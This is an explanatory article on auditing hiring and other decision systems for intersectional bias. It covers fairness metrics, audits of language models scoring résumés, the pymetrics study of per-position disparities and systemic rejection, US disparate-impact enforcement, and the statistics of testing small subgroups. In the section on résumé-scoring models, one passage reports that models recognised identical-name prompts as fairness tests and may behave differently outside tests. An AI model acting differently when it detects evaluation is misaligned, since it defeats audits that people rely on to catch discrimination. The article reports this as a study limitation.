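### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in a 1989 article, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. One of its main examples was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which a federal court in Missouri decided in 1976. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. When it later cut jobs during a recession, it laid off the most recent hires first, and all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Five Black women sued.

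The court considered sex and race separately. It rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. It told the plaintiffs to pursue the race claim by joining another case against the company. It refused to let them sue as Black women, partly because it feared that every new combination of attributes would create another protected class. Crenshaw objected that this approach protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

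Other courts have disagreed about the principle. In 1980 a US appeals court held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer treats Black men and white women fairly. The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view in 2016, in a case that Kanubala and Valera cite as an example of discrimination by combination. Trinity College Dublin's pension scheme paid benefits to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before the member turned 60. David Parris, a gay lecturer, couldn't have met that condition, because Irish law didn't recognise civil partnerships until he was over 60. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation and none by age, and held that the two together couldn't amount to discrimination if neither did alone.

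Crenshaw wrote in 1989 that Black women sometimes suffer the combined effects of race and sex discrimination, and sometimes a discrimination that isn't the sum of the two. A metric that detected only interaction effects would therefore miss the first kind.

### Whether fairness metrics tell the two apart

Kanubala and Valera tested this with artificial loan applications, so they knew exactly what bias was present. They generated five datasets of 10,000 people each. They assigned sex and race at random and gave each person an education level, an income, savings and a requested loan. The formula that decided who got a loan could include a term for sex, a term for race and a term that applied only to Black women.

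| Dataset | Sex | Race | Black women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Added | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Specific to the combination | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Both kinds | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

They then calculated four metrics that other researchers had proposed for intersectional fairness. Demographic disparity is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup selection rate to the highest. Elift compares each subgroup's rate with the overall rate, and slift compares it with the rates of other subgroups. Subgroup unfairness multiplies the gap between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population.

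All four metrics were close to zero in the unbiased data. They were progressively higher for bias by one attribute, bias specific to the combination, and added bias, and were highest when both kinds were present. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics respond more strongly to added disadvantage than to combination-specific disadvantage, which they take to define intersectionality.

That ranking depends partly on how the datasets were set up. In the combination-specific data, the term for Black women affects no one else, so fewer people lose out than in the data with added bias. The simulation also allowed sex and race to affect income and the other inputs. The order can change with different rates. In the earlier table of three models, demographic disparity is 0.27 for both the model with added penalties and the model that penalizes only Black women. Subgroup unfairness is 2 percentage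 points for the first and 3 for the second, the reverse of Kanubala and Valera's order.

Their combination-specific dataset also doesn't match their formal definition, which requires that sex and race make no difference on average. A penalty for Black women alone lowers the average for women and for Black applicants, so tests of sex or race alone could detect part of it. The researchers didn't test the harder case, in which the effects on different combinations cancel out in the averages for each sex and race.

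Their more basic point follows from the formulas. A metric built from gaps between subgroups measures the size of a gap, not how much of it comes from separate penalties. When the researchers strengthened either kind of bias, all four metrics rose steadily, so a given value could have come from either kind.

They also trained a logistic regression on each dataset and measured its predictions with eight metrics. Most metrics were higher for the predictions than for the data when the data contained added bias, alone or with the other kind. This may reflect the model as much as the metrics, since an ordinary logistic regression adds up separate effects and can reproduce added bias more easily than an exception for one combination.

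Kanubala and Valera recommend methods that trace how attributes cause the outcome, both individually and in combination. A simpler first step would be to report the interaction effect alongside the gap. This would show whether correcting each attribute separately could close the gap, though it wouldn't explain why the gap exists.

### Kong's objection to parity between subgroups

Kong's broader criticism applies even to a metric that separates the two kinds of disadvantage perfectly. Most computer scientists define intersectional fairness as parity between subgroups, and Kong thinks they have misunderstood both intersectionality and fairness.

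Kong argues that intersectionality is about systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, and that attributes matter because of those systems. Facial analysis software does badly on Black women because the training images include few of them. Kong traces this shortage to the people who collect the images, the lack of Black women among engineers, and a labour market in which poorly paid workers follow a client's instructions. Equalising the error rates would not change any of these conditions.

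Kong also sees a dilemma in seeking parity between subgroups. If auditors keep dividing groups by more attributes, they end up with individuals. If they stop, they have to choose which groups count, and Kong thinks any choice is open to the same charge of arbitrariness as testing race and sex alone. Limiting the audit to groups with enough data would exclude people who are rare in the data because of oppression. Some people don't fit any available category. Kong quotes the designer Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and sets off airport body scanners whichever button the operator presses, because the only options are male and female.

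Finally, Kong argues that equal rates are not always fair. If 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy PhD programme, equal rates could mean admitting ten of the men and one of the women. Kong cites a survey in which Black people earned about 1% of US philosophy doctorates, and would therefore accept two or all three of the women.

The first argument is right about causes, but it doesn't make measurement less useful. Kong's case against the facial analysis software relies on error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru calculated for four subgroups. Kong also calls such corrections a step forward but objects to treating them as the whole of fairness.

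The dilemma is harder to answer. Kearns and colleagues point out that some limit is unavoidable, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong. A limit based on data also needn't be a judgement about who deserves protection, since an auditor can report that a group was too small to test rather than that the model treats it fairly. But this reply works only for recorded groups. It doesn't help the traveller whom the scanner has no category for, and Kong is right that statistics can't decide which categories to record.

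The argument about admissions is over what institutions owe to people whom others have already disadvantaged. A metric can't settle that, and US law restricts Kong's preferred answer, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Someone who agrees with Kong would still need the admission rate of Black women to know whether the policy was working.

### Language models that score résumés

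Employers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to screen job applications. Researchers can test these models by changing only the name on a résumé, so that differences in qualifications can't explain differences in the results.

The clearest evidence of cancellation comes from *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). The researchers generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 kinds of entry-level job, with random but realistic education, experience and skills. They gave each résumé a random name that suggested a race and a sex, then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100.

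Women scored 0.452 points higher than men. Black candidates scored only 0.074 points lower than white ones, a gap that wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. The four groups looked quite different:

| Score relative to white men | White | Black | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 | +0.156 |

The average of the two racial gaps is −0.074, the same as the overall result. Black men's penalty was about four times the overall racial gap, because Black women's advantage over white women offset about half of the penalty and averaging over both sexes halved the remainder. The interaction effect is 0.379 − 0.223 + 0.303 = +0.459 points, slightly more than the gap between women and men.

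These are small differences on a scale of 100. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men, while white women would be 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be about 0.91, so even a four-fifths test on the combinations would not flag the gap. But the pattern was very stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 random samples, each a fifth of the data, Black men consistently scored below white men.

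They later also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Their 2025 VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, reports that all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men. In a 2024 University of Washington test, three other models also put Black men at a disadvantage, never favouring their names over white men's. But those models preferred women's names in only 11% of tests, so the advantage for women doesn't hold across models and tasks.

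Two further studies looked at race and sex together. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found significant interaction effects in several models that rated résumés, though the analysis was exploratory. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used real applicants who had declared their race or sex. One model, DeepSeek R1, narrowly passed the four-fifths rule by race, with an impact ratio of 0.809, but its lowest ratio by race and sex together was 0.620. The lower ratio may overstate the model's bias, because the applicants may have differed in their qualifications and the lowest of many ratios tends to fall by chance as the groups get smaller. The study also appears to come from a company comparing these models with its own product.

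In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call a candidate for a first interview. GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92 points, whereas An and colleagues had found that it favoured women when they asked it for scores. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names or men. Most favoured Black names, women or both, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

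The model that approves only Black men and white women would also produce two averages near zero. However, it would give different answers to the Black and white versions of every application, while the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested did so in between 2% and 15% of 24,024 pairs. This rules out a pattern that extreme in those models, but not a penalty of a few points for Black men offset by an advantage for Black women.

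Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested more recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for testing so many. The names covered eight combinations of race and sex, but the comparisons covered only four groups, so they too could miss effects that cancel out. When the researchers showed the models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models nearly always identified it as a fairness test, so they may behave differently when a request doesn't look like a test.

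Some 2026 evidence points away from cancellation. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each sex in six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. The average estimate was higher for men in every group, by about 1% to 3% overall, so the sex gap didn't reverse from one race to another. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models for an interaction between race and sex and found none, but those models were playing job-seekers, not judging them.

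Much of the missing evidence for the newer models may already exist. Gao and colleagues collected answers for Black men, Black women, white men and white women for each job posting, so they could calculate the interaction effect for nearly every model without collecting new data.

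## Disparities that disappear when decisions are pooled

Unequal treatment can also cancel out across decisions. Many employers buy screening software from the same vendor, which may build a separate model for each job. If one model favours one group and another model favours a different group, an auditor who pools all the vendor's decisions may find no gap.

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

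| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Selection rates in both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant, yet the totals across the two jobs are equal. Black people who want to work in finance gain nothing from the warehouse model's higher selection rate for Black applicants.

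Pooling can hide a disadvantage even when it runs the same way in both jobs. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants, and the finance model recommends 40% and 30%. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 for both jobs. But if 300 Black and 100 white people apply to the warehouse, and 100 Black and 300 white people apply to finance, the vendor recommends 210 of 400 Black applicants and only 200 of 400 white ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also create a false alarm. Even if each model recommends both groups at the same rate, the totals will show a gap if one group applies mostly for the job that is harder to get.

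### One vendor's decisions, position by position

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in real decisions, using records from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a role, pymetrics trains it to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. About 42% of applications are not recommended. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read,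 so the researchers treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

They first pooled all the decisions, then tested each position separately. A position failed for a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Failed before correction | Failed after correction | Group's applications that went to positions failing after correction |
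|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The pooled rates pass easily, since even the lowest ratio, for Black applicants, is 0.90. But about one in ten of the positions tested failed for Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these failing positions. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

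At the usual 5% level, 772 tests could produce dozens of false alarms even if every model were fair, so the researchers corrected for multiple testing. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which makes the threshold strict enough that only about 5% of the significant results should be false. This removed 54 of the 136 failures for Black applicants and 40 of the 46 for Hispanic applicants. Some of the 54 may be real disparities at positions with too few applicants to prove them. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in law, because an agency can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

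Failing positions received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, more than twice the average for the positions tested. The models for popular jobs weren't necessarily worse, because a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a larger sample, and a less popular position with the same gap would be more likely to pass.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains the pooled result with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the disparities cancel out. Cancellation probably isn't the main explanation here. Only four positions failed for white applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants, so few models can have strongly favoured opposite groups. Most of the effect looks like dilution. If nine equally popular positions have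 an impact ratio of 0.93 and a tenth has a ratio of 0.60, the average is about 0.90, which hides the tenth position's low ratio.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when positions are grouped by occupation. These are the results for Black applicants in four occupational groups:

| Occupation | Positions tested | Overall impact ratio | Failed before correction | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
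| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 15 | 8 |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 9 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 24 | 16 |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 2 | 2 |

Almost a third of the computing positions failed before correction, but computing as a whole passed. Architecture and engineering was the only group that failed as a whole, for both Black and Asian applicants, and it had very few positions. Employers hiring for the same job title don't necessarily use the same model, so an average across an occupation still mixes models that treat applicants very differently.

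The researchers also tested combinations of race and sex. Tests by sex alone found 17 positions that failed for women and one that failed for men. But 51% of Black women had applied to at least one position that failed for Black women, and 41% of Black men had applied to at least one that failed for Black men. Part of the increase is an artefact, because each group is now compared with the most successful of eight groups instead of four, and the highest of eight rates is more likely to be high by luck. The pooled rates were 53.0% for Black women, 58.2% for white women, 52.0% for Black men and 58.3% for white men. They show no extra penalty for Black women, since the racial gap was 1.1 percentage points smaller among women than among men. But pooling could hide opposite interaction effects at different positions, just as it hid the racial gaps.

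About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had reported it. More than half of the 1,746 positions therefore have no result for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that complete data would reveal more failing positions and more people affected. Both counts would probably rise, but the percentages could rise or fall, since people who disclose their race may differ from those who don't, and the untested positions may differ from the tested ones.

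The records also end in 2022 and come from a single vendor, which another company acquired that year. Software that scores people on games may behave differently from the language models that now read résumés.

### What the vendor's own analysis got right

In a 2023 analysis, researchers at pymetrics pooled decisions and found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues got similar results when they pooled the data, so the disagreement is over which decisions to pool. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should assess impact separately for each job, which makes sense because people compete for a particular job. But New York City's official example of how to audit hiring software also appears to merge data from different employers.

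The pooled analysis is still informative because it covers far more applicants than any single position has, and it rules out a large racial gap across the vendor's whole business. But it can't show that each employer's model is fair, so a vendor should publish both pooled results and results for each model.

Pymetrics also appears to have tried to prevent these disparities. It aims to remove bias from every model before use, and in a study that it funded, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. A model that passes a bias test before use can still fail one later if the applicants differ from the people in the test data. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how the models had been developed, so they couldn't tell whether this had happened or whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well.

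The company also gave independent researchers its data and had no right to veto their findings. Few vendors have done that, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage others from doing the same.

### People whom every model rejects

Applying to several employers gives a person fewer separate chances if those employers use the same model. Suppose two employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, a quarter of the people who apply to both will get two rejections. If both employers use the same model, half will. Each employer's selection rate is 50% in either case, so a test based on selection rates gives the same result, even if it covers every position and every subgroup.

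Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person applies to several positions and gets no recommendation from any of them. Some people will be this unlucky under any system. To estimate how many, the researchers use an independence baseline, the share of people who would be rejected everywhere if each position kept its actual selection rate but the decisions were unrelated. For someone who applies to *k* positions with selection rates $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, the probability is

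$$P(\text{rejected everywhere}) = (1 - s_1)(1 - s_2)\cdots(1 - s_k)$$

For three positions that select 60%, 50% and 50% of applicants, the product of the rejection rates is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Averaging this product over everyone who applied to *k* positions gives the baseline for *k* applications.

In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected by all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected by all ten. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, these figures would be about 3% and less than 0.02%. The researchers' baseline is more exact because it uses the rejection rates at the positions each person chose. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected everywhere they applied exceeded this baseline by far more than chance could explain.

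The figure for ten applications represents about 20 people, because only 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications represents roughly 3,600 people. Systemic rejection couldn't arise for the 84% of applicants who applied only once, at least within this vendor's records.

Companies shared 42 of the models, so an applicant rejected by one company would also be rejected by any other that used the same model. But few people applied to two such companies. More often, the models were different but evaluated the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for 330 days. If those models score similar play highly, one poor session can count against an applicant for most of a year.

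To find out whether systemic rejection is common in hiring generally, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name, race, sex and other key characteristics as coming from one person. Of the invented people who applied to two positions, 58.2% heard back from neither, compared with a baseline of 57.7%. Of those who applied to 16, 1.5% heard back from none, compared with a baseline of 1.2%. Across the whole dataset, the difference from the baseline wasn't significant. The researchers suggest that the excess of systemic rejections in the pymetrics data may result specifically from one vendor assessing everyone.

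This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability. If some would do badly in most jobs, competent employers would often reject the same people without sharing any software, and the rate would exceed the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the games predict performance at work, so they couldn't separate the vendor's influence from real differences between people. A better test would put the same applicants through the tools of several unrelated vendors. If rejections by different vendors overlapped much less than rejections by one vendor's models, shared software would be the likely cause of the extra overlap.

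The researchers tested whether some people were unacceptable to every model. They drew a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics run 939 of them through 495 models. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models, so whether someone was rejected everywhere depended partly on where they had applied. Since nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers then limited each person to a set made up of the models they had faced and any others that had assessed some of the same applicants. These sets contained 145 models on average. The share of people rejected by every model fell below 0.1% only when each person faced 25 models chosen at random from their set. If the decisions had been independent, ten models would have been enough.

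The people rejected everywhere may differ in race, sex and age, and share only a way of playing a dozen games. If that way of playing has nothing to do with the work, they suffer a diffuse bias, and they belong to no group that an auditor would think to name. If it predicts poor performance, the rejections may be justified. We can't tell from the pymetrics records which is true.

Regulators would struggle even to notice the pattern. Discrimination law covers listed attributes such as race and sex, and the workforce statistics that the EEOC collects from large employers don't track individual applicants across companies.

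### US enforcement after Executive Order 14281

Disparate-impact law was designed to use evidence such as the racial disparities at individual positions, but federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order whose stated purpose is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. The EEOC then directed its staff to close pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025).

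On 4 June 2026, the EEOC (2026) approved a new national enforcement plan. Colosimo reports in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* that the plan gives priority to intentional discrimination. Five days later, the Justice Department announced its opinion against the Uniform Guidelines. According to the department, employers can defend a hiring practice by showing that it is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. That standard is probably easier to meet than one requiring proof that a game predicts success in a particular job.

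Other agencies have followed. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Federal Trade Commission renounced disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Harvard Law School lists similar steps at the departments of Justice, Energy and Housing.

The shift towards pursuing intentional discrimination matters especially for software, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the order makes it hard for the EEOC to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. Workers can still bring their own claims, but a rejected applicant knows only their own result. To prove a disparity, they need the results of everyone who applied for the position, broken down by race, which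 the employer or vendor holds.

*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the law that the administration is trying to restrict. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the law applies the right test to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires, and that few other laws can hold automated hiring to account until Congress acts. The Justice Department objects that fear of liability pushes employers to take race into account. That objection arguably applies to a vendor that adjusts its models to narrow racial gaps, as pymetrics did. But it doesn't address whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and nobody outside the companies involved has the data to determine whether the pymetrics games do.

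In October the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that raises a related question about group totals, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). An association is challenging a school admissions policy that doesn't mention race but that it considers racially discriminatory. The court will decide whether such a challenger must prove an "aggregate disparate impact" on the racial group, measured against its share of applicants. Lower courts disagree, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). Some apply the strictest constitutional scrutiny only if a policy harms the group as a whole, while others also apply it if a policy harms an individual student. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the case could affect employment law too.

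## How small a group can be before a test finds nothing

An auditor who distrusts totals can divide them further, by job, by race and sex together, or by any other combination on record. Each division leaves fewer people in each group. The argument that auditors can't test most subgroups this way has three premises:

1. A group test compares one group's rate with another's.
2. A rate is reliable only if it comes from enough people.
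3. Each new attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, while the number of people stays the same.

The first premise is true by definition and the third is arithmetic. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count the subgroups that a European audit might have to cover in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They combine three yes/no attributes (such as whether someone is cisgender), three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups before including age. The average position in the pymetrics records attracted 2,404 applications, fewer than one per subgroup.

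The second premise needs a number, because "enough people" depends on the size of the disparity and on how many groups the auditor tests.

### How many people one test needs

Count each selection as 1 and each rejection as 0. If a group's true selection rate is *p*, a single decision has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent decisions divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

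$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 people, 5 points with 100 and 1.6 points with 1,000. An auditor needs four times as many people to halve the standard error.

Suppose a model selects 50% of all applicants but only 40% of one subgroup, which puts the subgroup exactly on the four-fifths threshold. At the usual 5% level, the auditor reports a disparity if the subgroup's observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The observed rate also varies around its true value of 40%. For the auditor to have an 80% chance of finding the disparity, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors below the cut-off:

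$$0.50 - 0.40 = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n}}$$

Solving for *n* gives 194 people. With half as many, the auditor would find the disparity about half the time, and with 20, about one time in eight.

This calculation treats the 50% as exactly known, which is nearly true when the auditor compares a small group with everybody else. Comparing two small groups with each other takes 388 people in each. Tests of error rates also need more data, because each rate uses only part of a group. A false positive rate, for instance, uses only the people who lack the predicted property.

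Subgroups in real medical data are often too small to test reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of models that predict clinical risks, covered 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest combination, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In simulations, a test had a 9% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates with 500 patients per group, and a 73% chance with 8,000. A simpler formula in the same audit suggests that just under 1,000 might be enough, so the exact number needed is uncertain. But 54 of the 78 subgroups had fewer than 500 patients, too few by either estimate.

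### Testing thousands of groups at once

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags a fair model one time in 20, so an auditor who ran it on 2,592 subgroups would get about 130 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each subgroup is then tested at a level of about 0.002%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the audit below 5%.

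The stricter threshold raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 4.27 standard errors, and the number of people needed in each subgroup from 194 to 650. For 2,592 subgroups of equal size, that means almost 1.7 million records.

| Subgroup's true selection rate, against 50% overall | People needed for one test | People needed per subgroup after correction | Records needed for 2,592 equal subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
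| 45% | 783 | 2,612 | 6.8 million |
| 40% | 194 | 650 | 1.7 million |
| 30% | 47 | 160 | 410,000 |
| 20% | 20 | 68 | 180,000 |

Real subgroups differ in size, which makes the totals much larger. If the smallest subgroup makes up one in 100,000 applicants, the auditor needs 65 million records to include 650 people from it. A less strict correction, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg method used on the pymetrics records, would reduce these figures. But even with no correction, detecting a rate of 40% in every subgroup would take half a million records.

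The same result is also weaker evidence of bias when an auditor finds it by searching many groups. Suppose the model rejects half of all applicants but all ten of the older single mothers who had recently moved. If each of the ten had a 50% chance of rejection, all ten would be rejected once in 1,024 times, which is strong evidence for an auditor who had decided beforehand to check this group. But among 2,592 fairly treated groups of ten, chance alone would produce two or three in which everyone was rejected, so an auditor who found these women by searching all the groups can't rule out chance.

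An audit therefore needs less data when it tests a specific suspicion. Hans de Zwart warned about migrant women in Amsterdam before anyone had counted their results, so the city could have tested that group without correcting for tests of thousands of others. A complaint from a group that has already done badly is a weaker reason to skip the correction, because unlucky groups are the most likely to complain.

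### A test that adjusts to the size of the group

The standard-error formula is unreliable in the smallest groups. If a model rejects both members of a group of two, the observed selection rate is 0% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, but two people are too few to determine the group's true rate with that certainty.

Ferrara and colleagues found such a case in Adult, a widely used dataset of US census records, after training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. One subgroup in the test data consisted of two girls under 18. The usual method estimated that their rate of favourable predictions was between 19.2 and 20.4 percentage points lower than everyone else's. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the result varies, gave the same range because every new sample of these two girls contained two unfavourable predictions.

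Their own test counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the standard-error method, known as a Wald test. Otherwise, it uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate is before anyone looks at the data. By default, the prior treats all rates within the group as equally plausible. The observed decisions then make some rates more plausible than others. The test draws many pairs of plausible rates, one for the group and one for everyone else, and subtracts one from the other. If the middle 95% of these differences includes zero, it reports no disparity. For the two girls, the range runs from −19 to +49 points, which is appropriately wide for a group of two.

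Suppose a model rejects 30% of all applicants. The test finds that a group is disadvantaged if the probability that its true rejection rate is below 30% is less than 2.5%, since a 95% range leaves 2.5% at each end. In a group of ten, that probability is 2.2% with six rejections and 7.8% with five, so the test needs at least six. It needs eight if the model rejects 40% of all applicants, and nine if the model rejects half.

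Some groups are too small to establish a disadvantage even if the model rejects everyone in them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this the "no-power zone". The resolution limit is the group size below which a test cannot establish a disparity of a given size, and for the largest possible disparity it depends on how selective the model is:

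| Share of all applicants rejected | Smallest group in which rejecting everyone establishes a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 99% | 367 |

Ferrara and colleagues give the limit of 35 people, and the other figures follow from the same calculation for a small group in a large population. If 35 people each have a 90% chance of rejection, all of them will be rejected about 2.5% of the time even without discrimination. After a Bonferroni correction for 2,592 groups, the limit rises to 109 people.

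Disadvantage is therefore hardest to detect at selective employers, though favouritism is easier to find there. If a model rejects 90% of applicants, ten rejections in a group of ten would not show that it disadvantages the group, but three selections would be enough to show that it favours the group.

Fixed thresholds do not account for group size. Ferrara and colleagues split each dataset into training and test data in 20 random ways and looked for gaps of more than ten points. For one small group of defendants in the COMPAS data, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, depending only on which defendants were in the test data. Their own test consistently found too little evidence. In a large group from the Adult dataset, the threshold missed a gap that was under ten points but too stable to be chance.

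Someone still has to choose the cut-off of 30 and the prior. The cut-off hardly matters, since the test found 1,159 violations across all the subgroups and divisions of Adult with a cut-off of 1, and about 1,097 with any cut-off from 10 to 1,000. The prior matters more in small groups. For 12 Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65, the default prior gave a range of −18 to +18 points. A strong prior based on the training data narrowed it to between −16 and +1, and a slightly stronger one might have led to the opposite verdict.

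### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Auditors who compare many groups often report only the biggest difference, such as the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates. This figure overstates the true gap, because chance probably helped raise the highest observed rate and lower the lowest.

If a model selects each of 5,000 people with the same 80% probability and an auditor divides them into five groups of 1,000, the highest and lowest selection rates will differ by about 3 percentage points by chance. With 100 groups of 50, they will differ by about 28 points, typically with one group near 94% and another near 66%. The impact ratio between those two groups is about 0.7, so a fair model would fail the four-fifths rule.

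Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six ways of summarising disparities across groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance. In simulations that divided about 5,000 people into between five and 150 groups, all six overstated the true disparity. As a result, a model can appear to discriminate more by language than by age merely because the dataset records 40 languages and 15 age groups.

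For the variance, they could calculate the error exactly. Let $\mu_k$ be the true rate in group *k*, $Y_k$ the observed rate and $\sigma_k$ its standard error. With *K* groups,

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

On average, then, the observed variance is the true variance plus the average noise. In the example with 100 groups, the noise is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. If an auditor observes a variance of 0.0032, subtracting the noise leaves zero, so there is no evidence of any real difference.

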